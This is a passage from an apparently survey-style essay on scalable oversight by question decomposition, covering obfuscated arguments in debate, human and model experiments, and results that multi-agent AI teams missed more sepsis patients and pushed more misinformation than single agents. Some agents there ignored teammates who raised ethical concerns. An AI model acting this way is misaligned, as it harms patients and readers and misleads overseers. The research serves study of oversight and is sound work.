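Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding the two factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater says that it is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but not which. The dishonest debater then keeps splitting each range in two. After 20 rounds there are about a million ranges, at most two of which contain a factor, so anyone who checks a range at random will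 almost certainly find nothing wrong.

You can argue for any false claim F using claims that are each very likely to be true. You pick a claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argue that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is true, it doesn't imply F, and if A is false, the first claim is false. You can then defend each of the two claims in the same way, which gives four claims, of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds you have 1,024 claims, each 99.9% likely to be true.

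A judge might learn to reject arguments about factoring, but honest physics arguments were also long and depended on many claims. In two of them, the debaters had reached about 30 claims after expanding less than half the tree. Their biggest disagreement about any one of these claims was between roughly 100% and 96%. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

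Barnes explained in the comments that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument in iterated amplification is a split that includes questions the model can't answer. A tree with such a split may look just like a good one unless somebody checks all of it. So people can trust a tree only if it is small enough to search or if it would take many mistakes to make it wrong. This problem can arise even if everyone in the tree is honest, since someone who badly wants a conclusion might keep splitting questions until no single step looks doubtful.

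The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. Barnes told AXRP that the team hadn't shown robustly in experiments that people can do this in general. They had made up a number of such arguments, looked them over and become pessimistic.

### Doubting an argument without finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, Alice, splits a claim into a few subclaims. The other, Bob, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and so on, until a person judges the last one. Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's errors and loses points if she is wrong. The rewards grow from round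 to round, so an honest Alice can make up for early losses once someone exposes Bob's errors.

Suppose Alice says that RSA-2048 has no factors below X and none above it. Bob can give each claim a 50% chance of being false. Neither of them knows where the factors are, so Alice can't tell whether his estimate for each claim is too high or too low, and on average she gains almost nothing by lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob always has a strategy of this kind that doesn't need much more computation than Alice's, provided she makes only a few subclaims at a time. The proof gives no practical way to find the strategy, so training would have to find it.

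If Bob can reject arguments by doubting them, he might also reject good ones. An honest Alice is sure to win only if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small ρ.

For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. At least a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the rest were no longer a majority of all the studies. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, there is at most a 4% chance of losing the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps that all have to be right may have a ρ of 100. Alice would lose with this proof even if it were correct, because Bob can't tell it from an obfuscated one. The protocol is therefore still safe when arguments are unstable,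 but it can't establish their conclusions.

Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), admired the proof but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol doesn't solve the original physics examples. But Barnes thought it possible that the honest debaters had used poor tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

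Brown-Cohen and Irving use a construction based on majority votes to prove that stable arguments exist whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence. But someone has to know that the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge can tell.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over many questions, not to each one. It requires Bob to know roughly what Alice knows, which is reasonable if they are copies of one model. It also requires the person who judges the last claim to be right. When Charlie Steiner asked what happens if people are systematically biased, Irving answered that this could make the complete tree unsafe even without using debate to speed it up. If everybody undervalues the swimmer's fear, even perfectly honest debaters will reach the wrong conclusion about surgery.

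### Ten papers that share an assumption

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies these worries to a plan many researchers take seriously, in which AI agents do the research needed to make the next generation of AI safe. Someone would have to combine all the results into one estimate of how likely it is that the next model is secretly pursuing its own aims. It argues that this could go badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

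Some pieces still require judgement after the job is split up. For example, someone might have to decide how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one. Methods like iterated amplification and debate rely on a person being able to judge each piece correctly, but experts may disagree here. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is still useful as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, and they say nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

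Combining the answers to subquestions may be harder still. The paper describes a hypothetical case in which ten research papers all suggest that the next model is safe but rely on the same theory of how models behave. To use invented numbers, suppose the model is initially equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance of danger is about 0.1%. If they depend so heavily on the theory that together they count as only one paper, the odds are 2 to 1 and the chance of danger is 33%. Treating the papers as independent in this second case would understate the chance of danger by a factor of more than 300, even if none of them contained a mistake.

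Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make this harder than human researchers do, because agents share weights and training data and can produce far more papers. Reading only the most important papers would leave fewer to combine, but readers would have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues make a conceptual argument and suggest experiments to test it, such as asking agents to forecast events that depend on each other.

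A question tree is particularly prone to this kind of mistake because some participants read the sources and others combine the conclusions. If six of A1's ten Reddit posts repeat the same news story, A1 might notice. But if six different participants each read one of those posts, none of them can notice, and the person above them sees six people who seem to agree. They could send their sources up with their answers, but low-bandwidth oversight leaves little room for that.

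## Experiments and experience with people who share out questions

You can learn something about how often a tree of people makes such mistakes by building a small one. Ought has done this with volunteers, and other researchers have paid online workers to do complicated jobs in pieces. Economists have also tested whether people behave worse when they share a decision or hand it to someone else. Their experiments matter most for the question of values, because nearly all the others measure only whether a group gets the right answer.

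### Programming in ten-minute turns

Between September and November 2018, Ought ran a game called Relay. The first player received a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. After a fixed time, they passed their notes and code to a second player, who had seen none of it before, and so on until somebody found the answer. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem.

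Wentworth wrote that each turn lasted five minutes, though he wasn't sure. *Solving math problems by relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans's write-up of the experiment, gives ten minutes. It reports that 103 programmers volunteered, started 40 problems and solved four, working 48 hours in total.

Four out of 40 is a poor result, but many of the relays barely started. Forty-eight hours allows 288 turns, so the average problem got about seven turns, or 72 minutes, roughly the time one person would have needed. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient working in relays, and say they didn't make a rigorous comparison.

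A participant gave Wentworth a bleaker account. Players spent their turns trying to catch up and often repeated each other's work. Then one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth took this to mean the players had utterly failed to split up the problems.

The results in the write-up are more mixed. On one problem, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. On another, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001. A player who commented on the write-up remembered opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read, but also problems where somebody had left a clear next step. One of these needed a fast test for prime numbers, which the player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. A question tree depends on people being able to find steps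 like this.

The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code. Many people had the chance to notice the mistake, but none had time to read and understand the whole program.

Before anyone played, Shah wrote down that he expected the relay to take more than fifty times as long as one person on one hard problem about cubes, which meant over 250 hours of work, or 1,500 players. He thought it would be hard to explain the problem even to a copy of yourself, and much harder to someone else. He was more hopeful about 45-minute problems, although he thought the fifth player might ignore the first four and work out the answer alone, which is close to what Wentworth's participant described. The experiment couldn't test the fiftyfold figure, because the players spent only 48 hours on all 40 problems.

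Relay was also a chain of people, not a tree. Ought (2018) didn't make players ask and answer separate questions, because it wanted to see what strategies they would invent. So the game is decent evidence that ten minutes is too short to take over someone else's unfinished work. It is weaker evidence about whether people can write questions that need no background, since nobody had to. It also doesn't test values, because players could check their answer on the website.

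### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought then switched from asking people to break down tasks to asking them to judge an expert's work in pieces. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes one of these experiments. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then defended the claim, even if it was false, with smaller claims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against the claim.

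Each judge saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely that step's claim was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if all its steps did. The judges made 2,722 estimates about 49 arguments, roughly half of them for true claims.

| What the argument contained | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Share of all verdicts that were right |
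| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

With the full arguments, the method accepted ten true claims and only one false one. This is encouraging because the judges couldn't have known the answers in advance. When they had to guess from the claim alone, they were right in 20 of 51 cases.

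Ought chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the results. If a claim is accepted only when the median judge thinks each step is at least 75% likely, only 60% of the accepted claims are true and the verdicts are right 55% of the time, little better than tossing a coin. The pass mark that did best for full arguments let one very sceptical judge reject almost any argument. It probably did well because judges tended to believe what they read, and gave even most of the false claims an average rating above 50%. A simple majority would have shared this bias. The experiment also didn't show that full arguments work better than quotations alone, although you would hope to see this if deeper trees are more reliable.

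With a less strict pass mark, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases the judges didn't notice that important evidence was missing. For example, one expert claimed that Ebert was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims were about the film's politics, its reception and Ebert's excitement that it was spreading. But he was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert knew this but couldn't say so, because they could answer only with quotations, and no quotation shows that something is absent.

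Other failures look like Dai's example of translators who see one word each. One of Ebert's reviews called some of a film's characters "rich kids" and "brats", which made them sound like high-school students, though he meant immature adults. This was clear from the whole review, which might be 5,000 characters long, but hard to show in a 200-character quotation. In another review, a whole paragraph made it clear that the film was good, but no single sentence did.

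These examples are the best experimental support for Dai's argument. The judges could read English well, but they misjudged what Ebert meant because they saw so little of what he wrote. Working out what the swimmer wants is a similar task. Ought expected larger trees to recover some of this context but hadn't tested that. Its employees also wrote the arguments and chose claims that suited a small tree, so the method might do worse on other people's questions.

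### Paid workers who never see the whole job

Crowdsourcing researchers, who study how large numbers of online workers can do small paid tasks, have had more success. *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016) describes the Knowledge Accelerator, a Carnegie Mellon University system that produces a researched report without any worker seeing the whole report. Workers earn a dollar for five to ten minutes' work, and a machine-learning program organises what they find. Other online workers rated the reports as more useful than pages from Google's top five results for the same question.

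This suggests that people can research something like the eye surgery question in small pieces. But the raters judged how useful a report seemed, and they weren't experts who could check it. The researchers had also worked out the steps in advance, and the program kept track of the overall picture. If the reports are coherent, the people who designed the system deserve part of the credit, much as Dai said about "human transistors".

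A plan made in advance works best when you already know how to do the job. *Huddler* (2016), which proposes stable teams of online workers, says that fixed sequences of tasks suit an assembly line but work poorly for jobs whose parts depend on each other in uncertain ways. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein followed 22 workers in six online teams building websites in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2018). The fixed plans helped the teams coordinate, but often stopped them from changing course when they learned something new. If a team discovers halfway through that the client needs a different page, somebody has to be able to change the plan.

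HCH has no fixed plan, because each participant decides what to ask next. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reviews earlier systems that worked this way. They can handle a wider range of jobs than systems with a fixed plan, but workers sometimes write poor subtasks or instructions for the next person, which can cause cascading errors and infinite loops. Hugh causes the same kind of loop if he passes every question on unchanged. When researchers let online workers plan a whole job themselves, the workers only partly succeeded unless the person who ordered the work supervised them.

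Some jobs are also hard to split, however good the instructions are. To solve a mystery from a pile of documents, you may have to notice that two details in different documents fit together. *Dropping the Baton* (2019) notes that when one group of online workers passes its analysis to another without an expert checking it, the work doesn't always succeed.

Copies of one person would avoid some of these problems. Online workers are strangers with little reason to care about the job, while Hugh would usually understand what another Hugh meant and would want the answer to be good. But two copies who each read one document would still miss the connection between the documents, unless one copy happened to mention the right detail.

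### Sharing a decision with seven other people

The participants in these experiments had no reason to do anything wrong. By contrast, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people, mostly students, €10 each to let healthy young mice die.

In one version, each person decided alone about one mouse. In the other, groups of eight decided about eight mice, with everyone choosing at the same time. Anyone who chose the money got it, and if even one person did, all eight mice died. The participants had watched a video of gas killing four mice, so they knew what they were agreeing to. (The laboratory would have killed all these mice anyway, so the experiment saved some of them. The participants learned this only afterwards.)

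A second experiment, with 481 people, replaced each mouse with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. It added a version in which the eight group members chose one after another, each knowing the earlier choices. The table shows how many people took the money.

| | Deciding alone | Eight people at once | Eight people in turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mice | 46.0% | 58.6% | Not tested |
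| Charity | 39.7% | 58.3% | 72.1% |

Sharing the decision therefore made people 13 to 19 percentage points more likely to take the money when they chose at the same time. The mouse result is fairly weak evidence by itself, since chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 25, but the same effect was clearer in the charity experiment.

Falk and colleagues think people excuse themselves by supposing that someone else will take the money anyway. The people who thought their own choice was least likely to matter were the most likely to let the mice die. Similarly, when people chose in turn, about 95% took the money once somebody before them had destroyed the donation. When the groups who had chosen at the same time had to make an unexpected second choice, the share who took the money rose by 12.5 points, while it barely changed among people who decided alone.

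Every group of eight killed its mice. This has more to do with the rule than with how the group changed people. The rule let any one member cause the harm, so the outcome depended on the least scrupulous person in the group. If each member had refused the money with a probability of 54%, as people who decided alone did, the chance of all eight refusing would have been 0.54⁸, or about 0.7%.

This part of the result would change completely for copies of one person. Suppose eight copies face the same choice and always decide alike. If the person would save a mouse, all eight copies save theirs, so about 54% of such groups would spare the mice. The excuse also becomes much weaker, because the other copies will take the money only if you do. So who is chosen as Hugh matters even more than who is chosen as one member of a committee.

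Participants in a tree also face a different temptation, since nobody pays C €10 to recommend the wrong operation. But the feeling that somebody else is responsible could carry over. B might not check A's list because B assumes A was careful, and C might assume that B checked it. Copies don't remove this problem, since they may all make the same assumption.

A group can have an advantage when one person acting is enough to bring about the good outcome. Campos-Mercade (2022), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, studied this situation with a model, a laboratory experiment and data on whether bystanders help in an emergency. Each person is less likely to act in a group, but the group has more people who might. The good outcome is more likely with a group if most people are immoral, and with one person alone if most are moral.

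As an invented example, suppose 90% of people would help when alone, but only 30% would when four others are there. The chance that at least one of the five helps is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, which is lower than 90%. In a less kind population, where 20% help when alone and 10% in a group of five, the chance that someone helps rises from 20% to 41%.

In the tree, the good deed that requires a sacrifice might be stopping to write a warning when something looks wrong. If Hugh is conscientious, it may be better to make one copy clearly responsible for this than to hope that one of a thousand will do it. The copies are all Hugh, so the group also can't count on one of them being unusually brave.

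### Handing a decision to somebody else

People in a question tree also pass decisions on to others, which may let them avoid feeling responsible. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three laboratory experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases got close to nothing.

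The person who hires such an agent never has to refuse anyone money and only has to keep hiring agents whose results they like. A participant in a tree has no such reason to prefer a selfish helper, because no participant keeps the proceeds. Training by reward is closer to the experiment. If developers reward the answers they like best without asking how the model arrived at them, they may get a model that does things they would have refused to do themselves.

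Delegating doesn't always make people less generous. Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, let people choose whether to divide some money themselves or have an agent divide it. Those who divided it themselves gave less than the agents did. The effect of delegating seems to depend on who ends up deciding and whether they have to please the person who chose them.

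Talking things over can also make people behave better or worse. Schudy reports in *Do People Tend to Behave Dishonestly in Groups?* that significantly more people behaved dishonestly after communicating in a group than when deciding alone. Hearing arguments for lying also made them think that other people were less honest. But Dörrenberg and Feldhaus (2022), in *How Does Group-Decision Making Affect Subsequent Individual Behavior?*, found no difference between groups and individuals in how they shared money. People who had taken part in a group decision were more generous afterwards.

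Groups may also judge differently without being more selfish. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reviews earlier research on people and finds that groups accept breaking a moral rule to benefit a larger number more readily than individuals do. Researchers disagree about why. Groups may reason more carefully or feel less stress, or their members may feel connected to each other. In one study, groups that discussed how to share limited resources also chose less equal divisions.

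This finding is harder for the tree to deal with than ordinary selfishness, because choosing a decent Hugh doesn't prevent it. If Hugh alone would never sacrifice one person to save five, but five Hughs who talk about it would, it's unclear which answer reflects his values. The group's answer might be the one he would reach if he thought calmly for longer, or he might find it easier to agree to something terrible in a group. This mostly concerns versions of HCH in which participants can hold conversations, because participants who exchange only one question and one answer have much less chance to persuade each other.

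### What companies can tell us about copies of one person

Real organisations provide far more evidence about splitting up work than any experiment, and Wentworth thinks this evidence counts strongly against question decomposition. His example is a business owner who asks a lawyer to write a contract. The lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants, so Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would write a much better one. People have had this problem for centuries and could make a lot of money by solving it, but he knows of no good general solution.

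This example matters for values as well as competence. The lawyer may be completely loyal and still write a contract that the owner would dislike if they understood it. A tree whose members are all honest could fail the swimmer in the same way.

A commenter who had worked on many engineering teams added that ten people can design a better product than one, but only because they constantly explain things to each other. The commenter said the project would collapse if they were replaced with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time. For example, the best way to fix a problem with a laser may be to change the software, which someone who knows only about the laser will never suggest.

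Another commenter thought companies obviously split work successfully, since nearly all start-ups that sell for more than $100 million have over 100 employees. Wentworth replied that a company may hire people because it is already valuable. He accepted that production lines and competitive markets split some problems very well, but his question was whether a group can succeed when no one person does a large part of the work. He thought a single important problem that people can't split could ruin a plan to make AI safe by splitting up work.

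That last step is too strong if the tree can detect when it is stuck. A system that answers most questions and reports that it can't split the rest would still be useful. However, Ought's judges often didn't notice that evidence was missing, so a tree can't be relied on to detect when this has happened.

Shah agreed that real organisations work badly, but he had more hope for HCH because its copies would have less office politics and could all follow one carefully designed set of rules. He also imagined each copy as a model that is only trying to do its task, without a person's other wants. He added that a tree a hundred levels deep might use methods that no human organisation could.

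He later added that large organisations often face outside rules that small teams can ignore, and that the tree presumably wouldn't face such rules.

Wentworth found the argument about rules convincing. He said that if rules are what make HCH work, they should be much more central to the proposals, and somebody should be testing them on people now. He was not convinced by the appeal to scale, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and you could defend almost any bad idea by supposing that it will work once it is big enough. Shah accepted that scale helps only if a somewhat larger group already does a little better than a smaller one. He mentioned scale mainly as a reason to distrust our intuitions about what such a huge group could do.

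The existing experiments hardly test the argument about rules. Relay's players had to invent their methods as they went, and most worked on only a few problems. Shah also thought they would have done better with 30 minutes each. So we can't tell from their failure how well a thousand copies would do after one of them had practised a good method for months.

Copying does less to help people catch up. The Relay player who remembered the ten-page documents said the game felt a lot like collaborating with themselves across time. When they returned to one of their own projects without good notes, they had to spend time working out what they had already done, even though they and their past self wanted exactly the same thing.

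The most important difference for values may be one that Shah didn't list. Wentworth thinks most bureaucrats are decent people who want to help, yet their organisations can do things that none of them would choose. This can happen because an organisation replaces anyone who refuses. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped to hide Enron's losses, said that if he had refused, the company "would have just found another CFO", though he added that this didn't excuse him.

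In a tree of copies, nobody less scrupulous can take Hugh's place. If he refuses a question, the next copy will probably refuse it too. But a participant who doesn't realise that a task is harmful could still split it into questions that all sound innocent, and every copy would answer them.

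## Experiments with models that split questions or work in groups

Researchers can run many copies of one AI model, which they cannot do with a person, so they can test how identical participants behave when they divide up a job. Most of these experiments check only whether the answers are right. A few recent ones come closer to testing values by comparing how a model acts alone with how a group of its copies acts when safety conflicts with another goal.

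### Early experiments with shuffles and novels

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tried the training loop on five small computing problems:

- finding where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle
- working out the value of a variable that depends on a chain of others
- adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern
- finding the length of the shortest route between two points in a network
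- finding the label that belongs to a point's part of a network

A script split each question into smaller ones. For example, it split the question of where a card lands after 40 shuffles into two: where the card is after 20, and where a card in that position lands after another 20. The model learned only from the combined answers.

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the correct answers, which is ordinary supervised learning. Amplification took only a little longer to learn, though it needed about twice as much computation per question because the system had to produce its own training answers. Amplification called the script between 6,000 and 24,000 times per problem, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. So if people could split real questions as well as the script split these, teaching a model to split questions might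 take far fewer examples than teaching it to answer them. But the tasks involved no value judgements, and the researchers said the results gave no evidence about whether people can split interesting questions.

Three years later, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) used people's judgements instead of correct answers to train GPT-3 to summarise novels. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People trained it by writing example summaries or choosing the better of two, looking only at the text the model was summarising, so they didn't have to read the book. Training on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

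For the final test, people read 40 popular new books and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and more than 15% got a 5, but on average they were clearly worse than summaries by people. Many read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than the summaries from individual steps, because mistakes at each level carried over into the levels above.

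Some of the mistakes came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Anyone checking the summary against that passage alone would have had no reason to object. Wu and colleagues also worried about love or resentment that builds up through small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. The swimmer's fear of operations could disappear from a question tree in the same way.

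### Does splitting reveal how a model reached its answer?

The reasoning a language model writes out may have little to do with its answer. For example, the model may pick the answer the user hinted at and then write a justification that never mentions the hint. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether splitting questions helps. They gave an Anthropic model 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore did. In one version, the model reasoned step by step in a single text. In another, it wrote and answered subquestions in a single text. In a third, the closest to a question tree, it answered each subquestion in a separate context, where it couldn't see the original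 question or the other subquestions.

In one test, the researchers planted a mistake in the reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the answer probably didn't depend on the reasoning. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer.

| | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions answered separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
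| Final answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Drop in accuracy after a wrong suggestion (percentage points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Answering the subquestions separately made the reasoning more faithful on both tests but lowered accuracy by about four points. The model also needed more of its reasoning to reach its final answer. The wrong suggestion had less effect because a copy of the model that is asked only when The Shins formed isn't given the suggestion.

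This is encouraging for anyone who wants a tree whose answers don't flatter the asker, but separate contexts also keep out useful information. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, got no answer, and asked it again. Relying on subanswers has a drawback too, since a third of final answers changed when a mistake was planted in one step. The experiment used a single model and mostly factual questions, so it doesn't show whether splitting questions would reveal a bad motive as effectively as it reduces a hint's influence.

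### Models that call themselves

By 2025, models could split questions without a script. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system for texts too long for a model to read at once. The system stores the text in a programming environment and gives the model its length and opening. The model then writes code that reads parts of the text and calls further copies of a model on any number of pieces. If the developers allow more levels, those copies can split their pieces in turn.

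One of their tests requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on its own, 58 with one level of calls and 76 with three. More levels didn't always help. On a related test, Qwen3-Coder, an open model, fell from 48 with one level to 32 with three. It often made coding mistakes, and its copies could make them too because they were also allowed to write code. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated the experiment with two other open models and found that a second level lowered accuracy. In one case the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

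People can still improve how a model splits a problem. On a set of long problems with linked parts, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% when it could call copies of itself. When Zhang and colleagues added hints about how to split the problems, it solved 65.6%.

Some newer systems closely resemble weak HCH. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), each subagent gets one piece of the task and can start subagents of its own, but it can't communicate with other subagents at its level. The model in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) solves each subproblem in a separate context and returns only the answer to the level above. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains models to decide when to delegate, what to ask and how to combine the results, jobs that Christiano gave to a person.

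Researchers mostly measure the accuracy, speed and cost of such systems. These tests, like the million-step puzzle, can show that a tree of model copies works, but not whether it treats people as a single copy would. Zhang and colleagues say that ways of building guardrails for recursive models remain "highly underexplored".

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) comes closer to judging the splits themselves. It points out that rewarding a model for solving its subtasks doesn't test whether they were the right subtasks. In its method, the copy that delegates a subtask first writes a weighted list of criteria for success, so it can't adjust them afterwards to suit the result. This helped most when the subtasks depended on each other. A participant could use such a list to require that C leave the swimmer free to refuse surgery. But the same model writes the list, does the work and grades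 it, so a consideration it tends to overlook may be missing from all three.

Some tasks may be better left unsplit. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) finds that subagents tend to help when the parts of a task are loosely connected, but a single agent often does better when the parts are tightly connected. In the eye surgery tree, looking up prices and complications is loosely connected work, but weighing them against one person's fears is tightly connected. The paper also warns that splitting can make failures harder to audit. Even if every subanswer is visible, it may be hard to see how the agents' work fits together.

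### Copies that discuss a moral dilemma

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* tested value judgements directly. Six models rated how acceptable it would be to harm somebody for the benefit of others. Each model did this alone and in groups of two or three copies that discussed each dilemma for six rounds.

In groups, all six models became more willing to accept direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Overall, the odds that a rating exceeded any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups. Acceptance of indirect harm, such as harm caused by flipping a switch, did not change significantly.

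Human groups shift in the same direction, but apparently because they focus more on consequences. Some of the models instead gave less weight to moral rules, and others became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. So a group of models may reach the same verdict as a group of people for different reasons.

The groups consisted of identical copies, so the shift can't be due to a less scrupulous member. Longer thinking might explain part of it, since the groups argued for six rounds. As with people, the result matters mostly for versions of HCH where participants can converse.

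### Teams with a safety goal and a business goal

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which teams did more useful but less aligned work than a single agent. In each task, a business goal conflicted with other people's interests. Ten of the 12 tasks were consulting jobs based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, such as a bank that raised its profits through discriminatory lending. The other two involved writing software. The researchers judged the consulting proposals mainly by the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

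On the consulting tasks, about a fifth of the ethical gap between single agents and teams of Claude Opus 4.1 arose because single agents refused more often. The rest remained when the researchers compared only proposals that did what the client asked. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

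In the transcripts, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, usually didn't. Some agents then ignored those who had raised concerns and stopped emailing them. These patterns may explain the result. They also count against the hope that a tree made of copies of Hugh is protected because nobody less scrupulous can take his place. All these agents ran on one model, but their different roles and messages were enough to make some object while others carried on.

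The gap depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared on the consulting tasks and on one software task, but stayed the same on the other software task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two GPT models. One of these models scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, so its score had less room to fall.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied the causes of the gap using newer Claude models. They compared a single agent with a team of nine agents, in which a manager split the work among eight programmers that couldn't message each other. All nine used the same model.

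In one task, the agents wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a perfect program would have to treat 27 of them, at an average cost of $1,445 across all patients.

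In the other task, the agents wrote a program that recommends 50 news articles. They had to keep misinformation to 5% of the list and reach five million views. This was also impossible, because even the 50 most popular articles had only about 4.3 million views in total. Of those articles, 72% were misinformation. The table shows how much worse teams did than single agents on the safety goal.

| Model | Extra sepsis cases missed (percentage points) | Extra misinformation recommended (percentage points) |
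| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap between teams and single agents on one task and the smallest on the other. Its teams missed about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than a single agent did. So you can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on a different task.

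The safety score measures only one side of a trade-off, so a program that treats every patient gets a perfect score. The results therefore show that teams make this trade-off differently from a single agent. Calling the teams' choice worse requires a further judgement, which is easy to make for sepsis because the teams saved money by missing patients who would die.

### How much of the gap comes from diffused responsibility?

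Srinivasan and colleagues suspected that each agent left safety to the others. An agent that writes one module may never run the whole program on patient data, and may treat any problem it notices as another agent's job. To test this, they had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it.

Teams tested, noticed and fixed problems less often than single agents did. Averaged over the five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team did. When the researchers compared runs that were alike in these three behaviors, the difference fell to 4 points. By this measure, diffused responsibility accounts for 84% of the gap.

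In the same comparison for the news task, the gap fell only from 12.4 points to 10.4, a 16% drop that could be due to chance. Teams rarely noticed any harm in this task, and no ordinary team of Mythos Preview agents did.

The 84% is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that diffused responsibility caused most of the gap. The researchers assigned runs to teams or single agents at random, but they couldn't assign which teams would notice a problem, so teams that noticed and fixed problems may have differed in other ways too. The model that read the transcripts also had each run's outcome, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

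Several obvious remedies didn't reliably help, including having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. The next table shows how many percentage points other arrangements added to an ordinary team's safety score, averaged over the models.

| | Sepsis | News |
| --- | --- | --- |
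| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written safety document for everyone | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One agent in charge of safety | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document and one agent in charge | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

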